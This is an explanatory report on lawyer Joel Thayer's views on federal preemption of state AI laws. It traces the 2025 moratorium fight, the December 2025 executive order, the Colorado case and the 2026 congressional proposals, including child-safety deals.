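# Joel Thayer's position on federal preemption of state AI laws

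## Who Joel Thayer is and what preemption means

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. States have written most of the United States' rules specific to artificial intelligence, and since 2025 Congress and the White House have argued over how many of those rules federal law should override. The best-known attempt was a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing AI-specific laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it in July 2025.

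Joel Thayer, a technology and telecommunications lawyer in Washington, came to this dispute as a conservative and a critic of the largest technology companies. He accepts that a national standard may displace state law if it protects people well enough to justify the loss. He stated that condition in the title of a 2026 op-ed for The Daily Signal, *If Congress Wants One National Standard for Online Child Safety, It Must Earn It*.

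### Career and funding

Thayer is president of the Digital Progress Institute (DPI), a small Washington think tank. ProMarket's author biography, *Joel Thayer*, lists him as a senior fellow at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a Vanderbilt University program on political economy and regulation, and at the America First Policy Institute, which veterans of Donald Trump's first administration founded in 2021. His work at America First covers AI and emerging technology.

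Earlier he worked in Congress for two Republican members, Lee Terry and Mary Bono. He clerked for Ajit Pai, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and for Maureen Ohlhausen, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. He was then policy counsel at ACT | The App Association, a trade group for software developers, and later an associate at the law firm Phillips Lytle. In July 2025, Emily Birnbaum of Bloomberg described ACT as backed by Apple and reported that it was running advertisements in four states against bills that Thayer supports (reprinted in Tech Oversight Project, 2025).

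The DPI dates from 2021. Nicholas Degani, a former senior counsel to Pai, co-founded it and is its chief strategist, according to Silicon Flatirons' *Nicholas Degani*. Its 2022 tax filing, excerpted in Intellispect's *The Digital Progress Institute*, gives its purpose as advocating "a pragmatic, bipartisan approach to the Internet economy". It is a 501(c)(4) "social welfare" organization, a type of nonprofit that may lobby and does not have to publish its donors' names.

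Few of those names are public. Cause IQ's *The Digital Progress Institute* puts the institute's 2023 revenue at about $1.4 million, nearly all from contributions, and lists three grants totaling $70,000. Two came from Mywireless.org and the Internet Innovation Alliance, which campaign on wireless and broadband policy. The third, for $25,000, came from the Coalition for App Fairness, an association of app developers in dispute with Apple and Google over app store terms. The coalition has a commercial interest in one of Thayer's main causes, though its grant was small relative to the institute's budget. In 2024 the institute itself gave $150,000 to the National Center on Sexual Exploitation to promote age verification by app stores, according to Grantable's *The Digital Progress Institute*.

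### How federal law displaces state law

The Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution makes federal statutes "the supreme Law of the Land" and requires judges in every state to apply them over conflicting state law, provided Congress acted within its powers. How much state law a given statute overrides depends on what Congress wrote and, where the text is unclear, on what courts think Congress meant.

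Under express preemption, Congress states in the statute that it overrides state law. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025), a guide that leans toward limiting state AI rules, gives the example of the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which bars states from regulating an airline's rates, routes or services.

Federal law can also displace state law without such a clause. Under conflict preemption, it displaces only those state laws that clash with it, either because nobody could obey both or because the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. In the 1980s, federal rules let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints while the technology matured. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a crash victim's suit under local law because it would in effect have made airbags compulsory, taking away the choice that the federal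 rules deliberately gave carmakers.

Field preemption goes further, removing all state law on a subject that federal law occupies, even state rules that don't conflict with federal ones. Nuclear safety is the standard example. A state may reject a reactor on economic grounds, but it may not write its own radiation-safety code for one.

A federal floor leaves states the most room to regulate. Congress sets a national minimum and states may exceed it, as they do with the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour.

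These categories overlap in practice. An express clause can cover a whole field or only conflicting laws, so the effect of a bill that "preempts state AI law" may vary greatly with a few lines of wording. Thayer's 2026 arguments depend on how broad the clause is. Courts also give states some protection through the presumption against preemption. They interpret federal law as leaving traditional state powers alone unless displacing them was "the clear and manifest purpose of Congress". Frazier and Thierer note that lawyers dispute how far the presumption applies when a statute has an express clause.

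In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a Carnegie Endowment study of earlier technologies, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) found that Congress typically replaces the state laws it removes. They add that under Supreme Court precedent Congress may not simply order states to stop legislating in a field; it must also create a federal scheme that regulates private conduct. Frazier and Thierer respond with cases from the 1990s in which Congress removed state rules without creating a new regime, including the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998. But that act dealt with a narrow set of taxes, and their other main example, the Telecommunications Act of 1996, covered an industry that the FCC already regulated. Neither act is comparable to removing most state law on a new technology that has no federal regulator of its own.

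Fu and Phillips-Robins also describe an arrangement similar to the one Thayer later recommended. When states began writing their own food-labeling laws in the late 1980s, manufacturers asked Congress for a single rule. State leaders feared this would bring weak standards and distant enforcement. Congress set strict federal labeling rules that states could enforce but not change.

### Children and app stores

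Before 2025, Thayer published more about children's use of phones than about AI. In December 2023, he and Kara Frederick, then head of technology policy at the Heritage Foundation, wrote an op-ed for The Daily Signal about courts repeatedly blocking state laws that made social media companies check their users' ages. Their example was Arkansas, where federal judge Timothy Brooks had suspended the state's law, partly because it exempted YouTube, which the state itself had cited as the platform children used most. Frederick and Thayer conceded that a law with such a large exemption could hardly justify its burden on adults' speech.

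Frederick and Thayer proposed moving the age check to the app store. They argued that Apple and Google, which control both the phone's operating system and the store, already know how old a device's owner is. When a social media app requested a check, the store would return a "thumbs up or thumbs down", and the app would receive no other information about the user. Frederick and Thayer addressed this advice to state legislators. They did not call for a federal statute instead or discuss preemption.

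In *The Case for App Stores to Age Gate Harmful Online Products*, an essay for the *Harvard Journal of Law & Public Policy*, Thayer (2025) disclosed that the DPI had helped design the App Store Accountability Act. By mid-2025, Utah, Texas and Louisiana had passed their own versions. Thayer wrote that states had been "the pointed tip of the spear" on child safety. His legal argument is based on contract law. A child who downloads an app accepts terms of service, and the law has long limited what companies may agree with minors. Because the act covers every app regardless of content, he argues that courts should treat it as regulating commercial conduct rather than speech. The app store's age signal also gives a developer "actual knowledge" that a user is a child, which makes it harder for the developer to plead ignorance under COPPA, the federal privacy law for children under 13.

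Critics doubt that the app store is the right place for the check. ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, objects in *App Stores Shouldn't Have to Parent the Internet* (2026) that such laws leave websites unregulated, create privacy risks and threaten adults' anonymous access to legal material. It prefers parental controls on the device that families can choose to switch on. The point about websites is especially awkward for Thayer, because he and Frederick had faulted Arkansas for leaving out a service that children use, and a child can open many of the same services in a browser. The courts have not settled the matter. Johnson's *Amicus Brief to the Supreme Court of the United States* (June 2026) asked the justices to undo an appeals court order that had let Texas enforce its version immediately.

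The campaign also put Thayer on the same side as part of Big Tech, the critics' name for the largest technology companies. Birnbaum reported that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had lobbied for the Utah and Louisiana laws, which put the duty on Apple and Google instead of on Meta. Three people familiar with the funding told her that Meta also helped pay for an advocacy coalition, the Digital Childhood Alliance. She reported no such payments to the DPI. Thayer told her that the split among the companies was useful: "When big tech acts as a monolith, that's when things die."

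Thayer used the states' success to argue for a national law. In a March 2026 article in *The Washington Times*, he and the child-safety campaigner Sarah Gardner pointed to the agreement between Republican and Democratic states and urged Congress to pass a federal App Store Accountability Act that would "establish uniform rules nationwide" (Thayer and Gardner, 2026). Thayer had also recommended the federal bill to a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee on December 2, 2025, together with the Kids Online Safety Act and the SCREEN Act, which deals with minors' access to pornography. He did not mention preemption in that testimony. He blamed chatbots for some children's deaths and said that the DPI wanted America to win the AI race, but "we do not believe children should serve as its casualties".

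### The privacy testimony

Thayer had addressed it directly four months earlier, on July 30, 2025, when he argued for a national privacy law before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology. The Senate voted on the moratorium that same month.

Preemption had already helped defeat that project. Brookings' *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation?* recounts that a broad privacy bill reached the House floor in 2022, but California officials lobbied against its override of their state's law and won over Speaker Nancy Pelosi. Congress tried again in 2024. In a letter published by the digital-rights group EFF (2024), a coalition of advocacy groups that wanted a federal floor objected to the new bill's preemption of state and local laws.

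In *Testimony of Joel Thayer* (Thayer, 2025), Thayer called the existing system "unsustainable" and told senators that "the broader the federal statute, the more important preemption will become". He explained that a narrow law seldom conflicts with state rules, whereas a comprehensive one would overlap with the privacy statutes that 20 states had passed by then. He did not ask for a federal floor, but he wanted Congress to be clear about what it was preempting and to leave state attorneys general the power to enforce. He named basic definitions, the creation of data rights and the list of prohibited data practices as "ripe for preemption".

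Those are the core of any privacy statute, so Thayer did favor overriding state privacy laws, including much of what California and Texas had enacted, provided that a real federal law replaced them and state officials could still bring cases. The testimony doesn't show what he thought before the moratorium fight, but it does show that within weeks of the Senate's vote he had no objection in principle to preemption. ACT | The App Association, part of his professional world, had already called a patchwork of state laws "unnecessarily burdensome" in a privacy paper while accepting enforcement by state attorneys general.

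Thayer was less supportive of a private right of action, which lets injured people sue for themselves. He pointed out that Texas's attorney general had obtained $1.375 billion from Google for the people of one state, while a nationwide class action over recordings by Apple's Siri assistant settled for $95 million, or about nine hours of Apple's profit by his estimate. The comparison does not prove much, because the cases involved different companies, conduct and laws. Thayer also warned against sweeping statutes, citing research that found Google gained market share after Europe's general privacy law took effect, while its smaller rivals did not.

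### The state AI laws at stake

Most state AI laws passed by 2025 were much narrower than those privacy statutes. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a count by New York University's Center on Tech Policy of 107 laws directly about AI, enacted by 41 states in 2024. Twenty-two states banned the use of AI to make sexual images of children or of people who had not consented. Seventeen restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure, and three limited the copying of a person's voice or likeness. Many of the other laws set up study bodies or funded research without regulating anyone.

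Supporters of preemption usually point to Colorado's AI Act, which applies to systems that help make "consequential" decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. Developers would have to document their systems, assess them for bias and take reasonable care to protect consumers from discrimination, with duties that begin before anyone has used the product. Governor Jared Polis had reservations about the law after signing it, and legislators postponed its start to June 30, 2026. Texas considered a similar bill but passed a narrower version in June 2025. That version mainly confirms that existing discrimination law covers AI, bans the intentional use of AI to violate constitutional rights and requires state agencies to disclose when they use AI.

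Frazier and Thierer stress a larger number, the more than 1,000 AI-related bills that legislators introduced in the first five months of 2025, most of them in the states. Most bills never pass, so their number is a poor measure of the burden on companies. But a few pending bills would have required more of AI developers than disclosure. A New York proposal would have barred developers from releasing a model in the state if it posed an "unreasonable" risk of deadly or very costly incidents.

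## The 2025 moratorium and Thayer's case against Big Tech

The moratorium would have suspended many of these state laws at once. In 2024 Adam Thierer, a technology analyst at the free-market think tank R Street Institute, proposed a pause on state AI regulation. In May 2025 Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, put a version of it into President Trump's tax and spending package, the One Big Beautiful Bill.

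### The House text

Section 43201 of the bill would have given the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize its computer systems with commercial AI. It would also have barred states and local governments from enforcing, for ten years, any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". A legislature could still have passed such a law, but officials could not have applied it before 2035. This was express preemption, and the bill set no federal rules to replace the state ones.

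Automated decision systems were the broadest of the three categories. The text reprinted in the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) defined them as any process based on machine learning, statistics or data analytics that produced a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making". That might include TikTok's For You feed, as the Heritage Foundation's Daniel Cochrane argued in *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers* (2025). If so, the moratorium could have suspended laws in at least 12 states that require parental consent or age verification before minors use social media. The app store laws that Thayer's institute helped design looked safer because they regulate access to apps, not the algorithms inside them. But if a store used software to estimate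 its customers' ages, that software might also have counted as an automated decision system.

The bill exempted laws that mainly remove obstacles to AI or speed up permits, requirements that treat AI like other technology doing a comparable job, and reasonable fees. It also exempted any provision backed by a criminal penalty. Frazier and Thierer describe the first three as separate exceptions, under which ordinary consumer protection and civil rights law would have continued to apply to AI. But the drafters joined them with "and". Read literally, the bill required a law to both promote AI and avoid singling it out to qualify, and few consumer protection laws promote AI. Courts might have saved general laws by holding that they don't "regulate" AI, though probably only after long litigation.

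Even the provision's supporters had trouble saying what a state could still do. Frazier and Thierer advised states to strengthen discrimination rules for all automated decision-making systems in lending rather than write a law against "AI-driven discrimination in loan applications." But the moratorium covered automated decision systems by name, so it would probably have blocked the stronger rules too, unless they treated manual lending the same way.

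The House passed the bill on May 22, 2025, by 215 votes to 214. Its drafters had made two late changes, limiting the moratorium to AI "entered into interstate commerce" and adding the exemption for criminal penalties, according to *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, a report from IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. The exemption gave states an odd incentive to make breaking an AI rule a crime, since doing so could have protected the rule from the moratorium.

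### The Senate rewrite and the broadband money

Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass fiscal legislation by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. The Byrd rule keeps "extraneous" policy out of such bills. Any senator may object to a provision, and the Senate parliamentarian advises whether it breaks the rule. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes, and Republicans held 53 seats.

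A provision fails the Byrd rule if it has no effect on the budget or only an effect that is "merely incidental" to its policy purpose. Frazier and Thierer report that supporters of the House text pointed to the $500 million and argued that a single national AI market would raise tax revenue. Neither argument was strong. The department could have spent the money on its computers whether or not states enforced their AI laws, and almost any economic policy eventually affects tax revenue.

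Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. His version offered $500 million for AI projects through BEAD, the federal broadband program, to states that observed a ten-year "temporary pause" on their AI laws. This was no longer strictly preemption, because states that refused the money could keep enforcing their laws. The parliamentarian cleared the provision on June 21.

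Supporters and opponents disagreed about how much money a state would put at risk. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the Senate version would have restricted access only to the new $500 million. Cochrane and Fitzhenry (2025), in *Senate’s Rebranded AI Moratorium Is Fatally Flawed*, argued that a state accepting any of it would also risk its earlier broadband grants, because the Commerce Department could withdraw those from any state that broke the pause. They cited researchers at the Institute for Law and AI who read the clause as covering all $42.45 billion in the program. Even a state that turned down the new money might have been at risk, because the department could have withdrawn an old grant for some other reason, such as poor performance, and reissued it with the pause as a condition. Cochrane and Fitzhenry called widespread use of this route only "conceivable".

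Their other objection holds on either reading of the Senate version. California and New York, the two states that supporters most wanted to restrain, could afford to refuse the money, while smaller, rural and often conservative states needed it. California's broadband award was $1.9 billion, against an annual state budget of about $327 billion, and New York's was $664.6 million, against roughly $254 billion. If the Senate version applied only to the new fund, California had even less reason to comply.

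### The five-year compromise and the vote

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee led the opposition among Senate Republicans. Her state has a large music industry and had passed the ELVIS Act, which protects performers against AI copies of their voice and likeness. Cruz insisted that the moratorium "explicitly and unambiguously excluded" the ELVIS Act because the act was a law of general applicability. But Tennessee's Republican attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, wrote that the provision's broad definitions still created "too much risk" for that law and others, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported.

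Blackburn first tried to narrow the measure. At the end of June, she and Cruz agreed to cut the pause to five years and exempt certain state laws, including those on child safety and on performers' voices and likenesses. The exemption covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy group, objected that this condition arguably left states unable to enforce the laws the exemption was supposed to protect. For example, a law against voice cloning is meant to burden voice-cloning software, and a company could cite that burden in court.

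More than 130 organizations raised the same point in a letter on June 30. Cruz would not remove the wording, and Blackburn abandoned the deal that night, according to IAPP. In a statement published in MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*, she said that until Congress passed "federally preemptive" laws, such as the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy statute, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens." She therefore accepted preemption as part of a federal law that protected people. A month later, Thayer asked the Senate for a similar exchange on privacy.

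Blackburn then joined Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, in an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1, during a 27-hour session of votes on amendments. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the moratorium. The Senate passed the rest of the bill 51 to 50 later that day, and Trump signed it on July 4.

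The margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption. Cruz himself voted to strike the moratorium once the deal had collapsed. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, attributed the defeat to the way Republicans had drafted the measure to satisfy the reconciliation rules, rather than to near-unanimous opposition to a ban on state AI laws. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, had wanted a shorter pause, until the end of Trump's term, to force Congress to write its own rules. Guthrie conceded that House leaders had not discussed the idea enough with fellow Republicans, but he still supported it. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, quoted him as saying, "hopefully we're gonna have to have state preemption in the end".

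### The argument among conservatives

Democrats were united against the moratorium, so whether it passed depended on a dispute among Republicans. Both Republican sides wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, and both claimed to be protecting the public from the largest technology companies.

Thierer made the fullest case for limiting state law. During the moratorium fight, he had warned of "the Mother of All Regulatory Patchworks." That September, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025), he argued to a House subcommittee that differing state rules would do more harm in AI than in most industries. A developer sells the same system nationwide, so it will tend to build to the strictest large state's rules. If California's rules bind everyone else, a state that prefers lighter regulation can't try it, and the states can't be the laboratories of democracy that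 defenders of state regulation call them.

Thierer also objected to the cost of complying with differing state laws. He noted that pending bills used different definitions of "high risk" AI, of a "consequential decision" and even of artificial intelligence. Startups often can't afford the lawyers that large companies can hire to reconcile these definitions. He also relied on Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce. Courts may strike down a state law if its burden on other states clearly outweighs its local benefits, but Thierer wanted Congress to act without waiting for those cases. He said that letting the patchwork grow would be "shooting ourselves in the foot" in the competition with China.

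This argument is persuasive for rules on how companies build and test the most capable models, because a developer can hardly train a separate one for each state. It is much weaker for laws on AI-made campaign videos or laws that require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human, because a company can adjust what it does by location. Thierer allowed for some of this difference in September, when he proposed an alternative to another moratorium. Congress would override state rules on the most advanced models and state requirements for bias audits, but states could still punish harmful uses of AI under general law, a distinction the House text had not made.

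Cruz relied more on history and on China. He told the Daily Caller News Foundation that in the 1990s President Clinton chose light regulation of the internet while Europe chose heavy regulation, and American companies pulled ahead. Europe's technology industry differed from America's in many other ways, including access to investment, so the comparison can't show how much regulation mattered. Cruz also said that if the United States lost the AI race, "the Chinese communists" would hold "the dominant economic position for the next generation", and that state rules would crush small AI companies and let the largest ones corner the market. Axios reported that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued the pause would help prevent an "AI Doomerism" that he saw spreading on the American and European left.

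Blackburn replied that there was no federal law to replace the patchwork. She told the Senate that Congress had failed to pass laws on children's safety online or on copying artists' work, and that the states had passed them. Her argument explains why senators who accepted a national standard in principle would not suspend state laws before they had one. It doesn't refute Thierer on costs, since state laws can be expensive and still be the only protection available.

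Mike Davis, founder of the conservative Article III Project, made the populist case against the moratorium on the podcast of Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, who also opposed it. Davis called it "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists" and urged listeners to call their senators. He also said he had texted Trump advising him to stay neutral, as the Associated Press reported in *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). Davis's main fear was censorship. Florida and Texas had passed laws to stop platforms from suppressing conservative users, and he argued that AI companies would be free to ignore them. His argument depended on the same broad definition that worried Cochrane. If software that ranks or removes posts counted as an automated decision system, the moratorium could block state laws governing it.

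Heritage's position was closer to Thierer's than the public quarrel suggested. Cochrane agreed that California and Colorado were imposing "European-style" rules that hurt small developers, and he recommended narrow federal limits on such laws, but he objected to a blanket ban. He wrote that states had been the first to protect children and would also need to respond to AI's effects on workers, for which Congress had no plan. After the vote, Heritage's *A Federalist Approach to AI Policy* called the moratorium's scope and duration excessive.

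By then, opposition had spread well beyond Washington. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general from both parties objected, as did 260 Republican state legislators in a joint letter with a nearly equal number of Democrats. The Institute for Family Studies, which also opposed the moratorium, reported a poll in which Trump voters rejected it by more than 20 percentage points, according to a roundup by the Tech Oversight Project (2025). Thierer told the Associated Press that animosity toward Big Tech had been "the differentiating factor".

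### Thayer's op-ed of June 2025

Thayer shared that animosity and published an attack on the AI companies while the Senate was still negotiating. *To Fight Fake News, We Must Rein in AI* (Thayer, 2025) appeared in The Daily Signal on June 25, four days after the parliamentarian cleared Cruz's text and one day before the same outlet ran Cochrane and Fitzhenry's article. It is about copyright and the news business and does not mention the moratorium.

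Thayer begins with ownership, arguing that AI companies copy articles, images and voices from the internet without permission or payment, as if people gave up their rights by putting their work online. He considers this a threat to competition in news as well as a loss to writers. Small conservative publishers such as The Daily Wire and Blaze Media use paywalls to fund their reporting and compete with *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*. If an AI company can take articles from behind the paywall, readers have less reason to subscribe. The publishers then lose their advantage, and the technology companies become, in his words, "the ultimate distributor of our information".

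Thayer expects political harm to follow. He accuses Big Tech of censoring views it dislikes, cites a Brookings finding of left-leaning bias in AI-generated answers, and argues that this bias will spread through the news as automated writing replaces reporters. He would let publishers enforce their property rights, so that a company would need permission to use an article, or at least could not take articles from behind a paywall.

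The economic part of this argument doesn't depend on the political part, because even a neutral chatbot could take a publisher's subscribers by summarizing its articles. But Thayer gives no figures for lost subscriptions, and he also says that the smaller outlets are "outpacing" the large ones, which makes the danger look less immediate. He also doesn't discuss whether requiring AI companies to get permission might strengthen the companies he wants to restrain, since Google and Meta can afford to license news archives more easily than a new AI company can. Five weeks later he warned senators of a similar effect from Europe's privacy law.

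Thayer writes that Google and Meta say they need free use of data to keep America's lead in AI. He calls this "complete hokum" and the companies "hardly our national AI champions" because of their dealings with Beijing. He cites Google's work on Project Dragonfly, a censored Chinese search engine; evidence that Meta "may have" given the Chinese Communist Party AI tools for surveillance; and a deal under which he says Apple weakened its encryption in China.

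These charges bear on the companies' sincerity but don't refute their argument, since stricter copyright rules could slow American developers relative to Chinese ones whatever Google once planned to build in China. Google had abandoned Dragonfly by 2019, and none of Thayer's examples applies to OpenAI or Anthropic, two leading American developers he does not discuss. Cruz and Thierer used the China argument to limit state regulation instead, and Thayer did not extend his criticism to them.

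His copyright argument doesn't imply a view on state power either. Copyright is almost entirely federal law, so a state could do little to give publishers the protection he wanted, with or without a moratorium. Thayer comes closer to the Senate dispute when he complains in the op-ed that AI companies can use a person's face and voice without paying. Protections against this come mainly from state laws such as the ELVIS Act, but he mentions neither that law nor the effort to suspend it, and asks only that "our government" protect intellectual property.

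Neither Thayer nor the Digital Progress Institute is known to have made a statement on the moratorium during those months. The institute did not sign the June 30 letter against the Blackburn-Cruz compromise, although the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which the institute had funded the year before, did.

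## White House and congressional attempts after the moratorium

Republican leaders tried again within five months, circulating new language in November 2025 to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). They hoped to attach the language to the National Defense Authorization Act, the military policy bill that Congress passes every year, where a provision can become law without a separate vote. That month, Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", as Jung recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026).

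The defense bill was outside budget reconciliation, so the Byrd rule didn't apply, but the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate. The Institute for Law & AI calculated that any moratorium outside reconciliation would need seven Democratic votes, and it thought the defense bill attempt was unlikely to succeed. In December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise announced that Congress would leave preemption out of the bill. In *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, MacKenzie credits public opposition, including a letter from more than 290 state lawmakers. MacKenzie works for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that opposed the measure. The shortage of Democratic votes probably mattered at least as much as public opposition.

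### The executive order

The White House had already drafted an executive order as an alternative to legislation, and the draft leaked on November 20. According to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025), the administration apparently held the order back while Congress made its attempt. Trump signed it as Executive Order 14365 on December 11. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and directs federal agencies to act against state laws until Congress writes that standard.

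The order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court. The task force could argue that a law burdened interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempted it, or that it was unlawful for some other reason. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs". The order singles out Colorado's AI Act on the grounds that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false results.

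States on the Commerce list would lose access to BEAD's "non-deployment funds", broadband money that the administration had saved by cutting the program's costs. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their own grants. A state that already had an offending law could keep such a grant by promising not to enforce the law while it received the money. Cruz had tried to put a similar condition on broadband money in June 2025, but he was asking Congress to write it into statute. An agency can attach only conditions that existing statutes allow, so the order limits the BEAD penalty to "the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

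The order also directed two White House advisers to draft a preemption bill that would leave in place state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure, and a state's own purchase and use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the draft bill, so the order does not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law or the Commerce Department from listing one.

An executive order cannot void a state law by itself. The law firm Ropes & Gray explains that preemption has to come from a statute or from a regulation that Congress has authorized, and the order is neither. Even where federal law preempts a state law, someone has to raise preemption in court. A company can raise it as a defense when the state takes action against it, or sue beforehand if it faces a credible threat of enforcement. The federal government can support the company or bring its own suit, and another state might sue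 if it could show an injury. Until a court rules, companies have to obey the state law.

The available legal theories were also weak. The Supreme Court has held that a state law isn't invalid merely because it has effects in other states, and most state AI laws don't favor local developers over outsiders. States have long enforced their own consumer protection laws alongside the FTC's statute, and lawyers have not usually read that statute as displacing state laws. The FCC's express power to preempt covers telecommunications services, and the order doesn't explain how AI would count as one. Ropes & Gray adds that the order acknowledges there is no national AI standard, which makes it hard to argue that state laws conflict with one.

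Most agencies were slow to act. The Justice Department created its task force on January 9, 2026, but Jung found that the Commerce Department had published neither its list nor its BEAD notice by late June. The FCC had not missed its deadline, which ran from the publication of the list.

### Colorado

The task force's first case concerned Colorado. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the state's AI Act. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Three days later, the court blocked all enforcement. On May 14, Governor Polis signed a replacement law that relies mainly on notices to consumers. EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*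 (2026).

Jung, a lawyer at the free-market group TechFreedom, counts this as the task force's first win. It was a win in practice, but Colorado replaced the law before any court ruled on its constitutionality, so the case set no precedent against other states. The legislature had already delayed the law and Polis had reservations about it, so the lawsuit probably sped up the state's retreat more than it caused it. Jung concedes that a lawsuit can challenge only one law at a time and that the department had relied on a private company to sue first.

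The FTC was more than three months late with its part of the order. On July 1 it asked for comments on a statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Colorado had already abandoned that law. EPIC replied that the FTC had no authority to preempt state law.

Other states kept legislating. Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, had asked him to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

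### The March framework and the Obernolte-Trahan draft

The White House had meanwhile returned to Congress with a four-page framework, published on March 20, 2026, that asked legislators to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States would still be able to enforce laws of "general applicability", including those that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. They would not be able to regulate AI development, punish a developer for a third party's unlawful use of its model, or unduly burden the use of AI for anything that would be legal without it. As a recommendation, the framework had less immediate effect than the executive order, but Congress could give its proposals the legal force that the order lacked.

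Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* objects that neither of the framework's key phrases has an established meaning in preemption law. "Undue burden" comes from the interstate commerce cases, but the framework left out the local benefits that courts weigh in them. The other phrase is unclear when applied to a law that requires bias audits of hiring software. Such a law enforces a general rule against discrimination, but its text is about AI, and the framework didn't explain which of these facts would determine whether it is preempted. Blackburn's deal with Cruz had collapsed over very similar wording the summer before. The framework also offered little in return for the lost state laws, since the only new duties it proposed for AI developers concerned children.

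Several members of Congress were writing their own bills. Blackburn's draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, relied on conflict preemption. Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell proposed that a federal AI center help agencies develop voluntary best practices. Jung argues this would let agencies occupy the whole field and displace state law by implication. That seems doubtful, because voluntary practices aren't binding and a court would need some sign that Congress meant to exclude the states.

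The most developed proposal came from two House members, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their draft Great American AI Act, covered in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), appeared on June 4. Like the moratorium, it used express preemption, but only for three years and only against state rules "specifically targeting artificial intelligence model development", where the case against a patchwork of state laws is strongest. States could still regulate how people sell and use AI products. Unlike the moratorium, the draft also set federal rules for developers.

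The draft still met resistance. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for the safety of the most advanced models, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written because its preemption was so sweeping. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who co-chairs a House commission on AI, denounced all efforts to preempt the states. Anthropic wanted courts to read the preemption clause narrowly and resolve any ambiguity in the states' favor.

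On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, as Baeza Garcia reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). The bill covers only developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It preserves general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, and protections for minors.

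Those three areas are the core of the leading state laws on advanced AI, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and creates a state oversight office. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Even a narrow federal clause could therefore have displaced much of these states' laws.

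### Children's safety as the price of preemption

Blackburn was negotiating a different deal with the White House. In June, administration officials held meetings to test support for a package that reportedly included the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act on digital copies of people's voices and likenesses, and the App Store Accountability Act, which Thayer's institute had helped design. In return, Loesel explains in *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption* (2026), the administration would get what Blackburn's office called "subject-matter" preemption, which would bar states from regulating the topics the package covered but still let them regulate the rest of AI.

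In *If Congress Wants One National Standard for Online Child Safety*, published on July 16, Thayer (2026) interpreted the talks as an attempt at conflict preemption, which he favored. Blackburn's phrase may imply something stronger. If the deal barred states from regulating the covered topics at all, it would be field preemption within a small field. It would also affect child safety, which the executive order had directed its drafters to leave to the states. The negotiators had not published a text, so the deal's scope remained uncertain.

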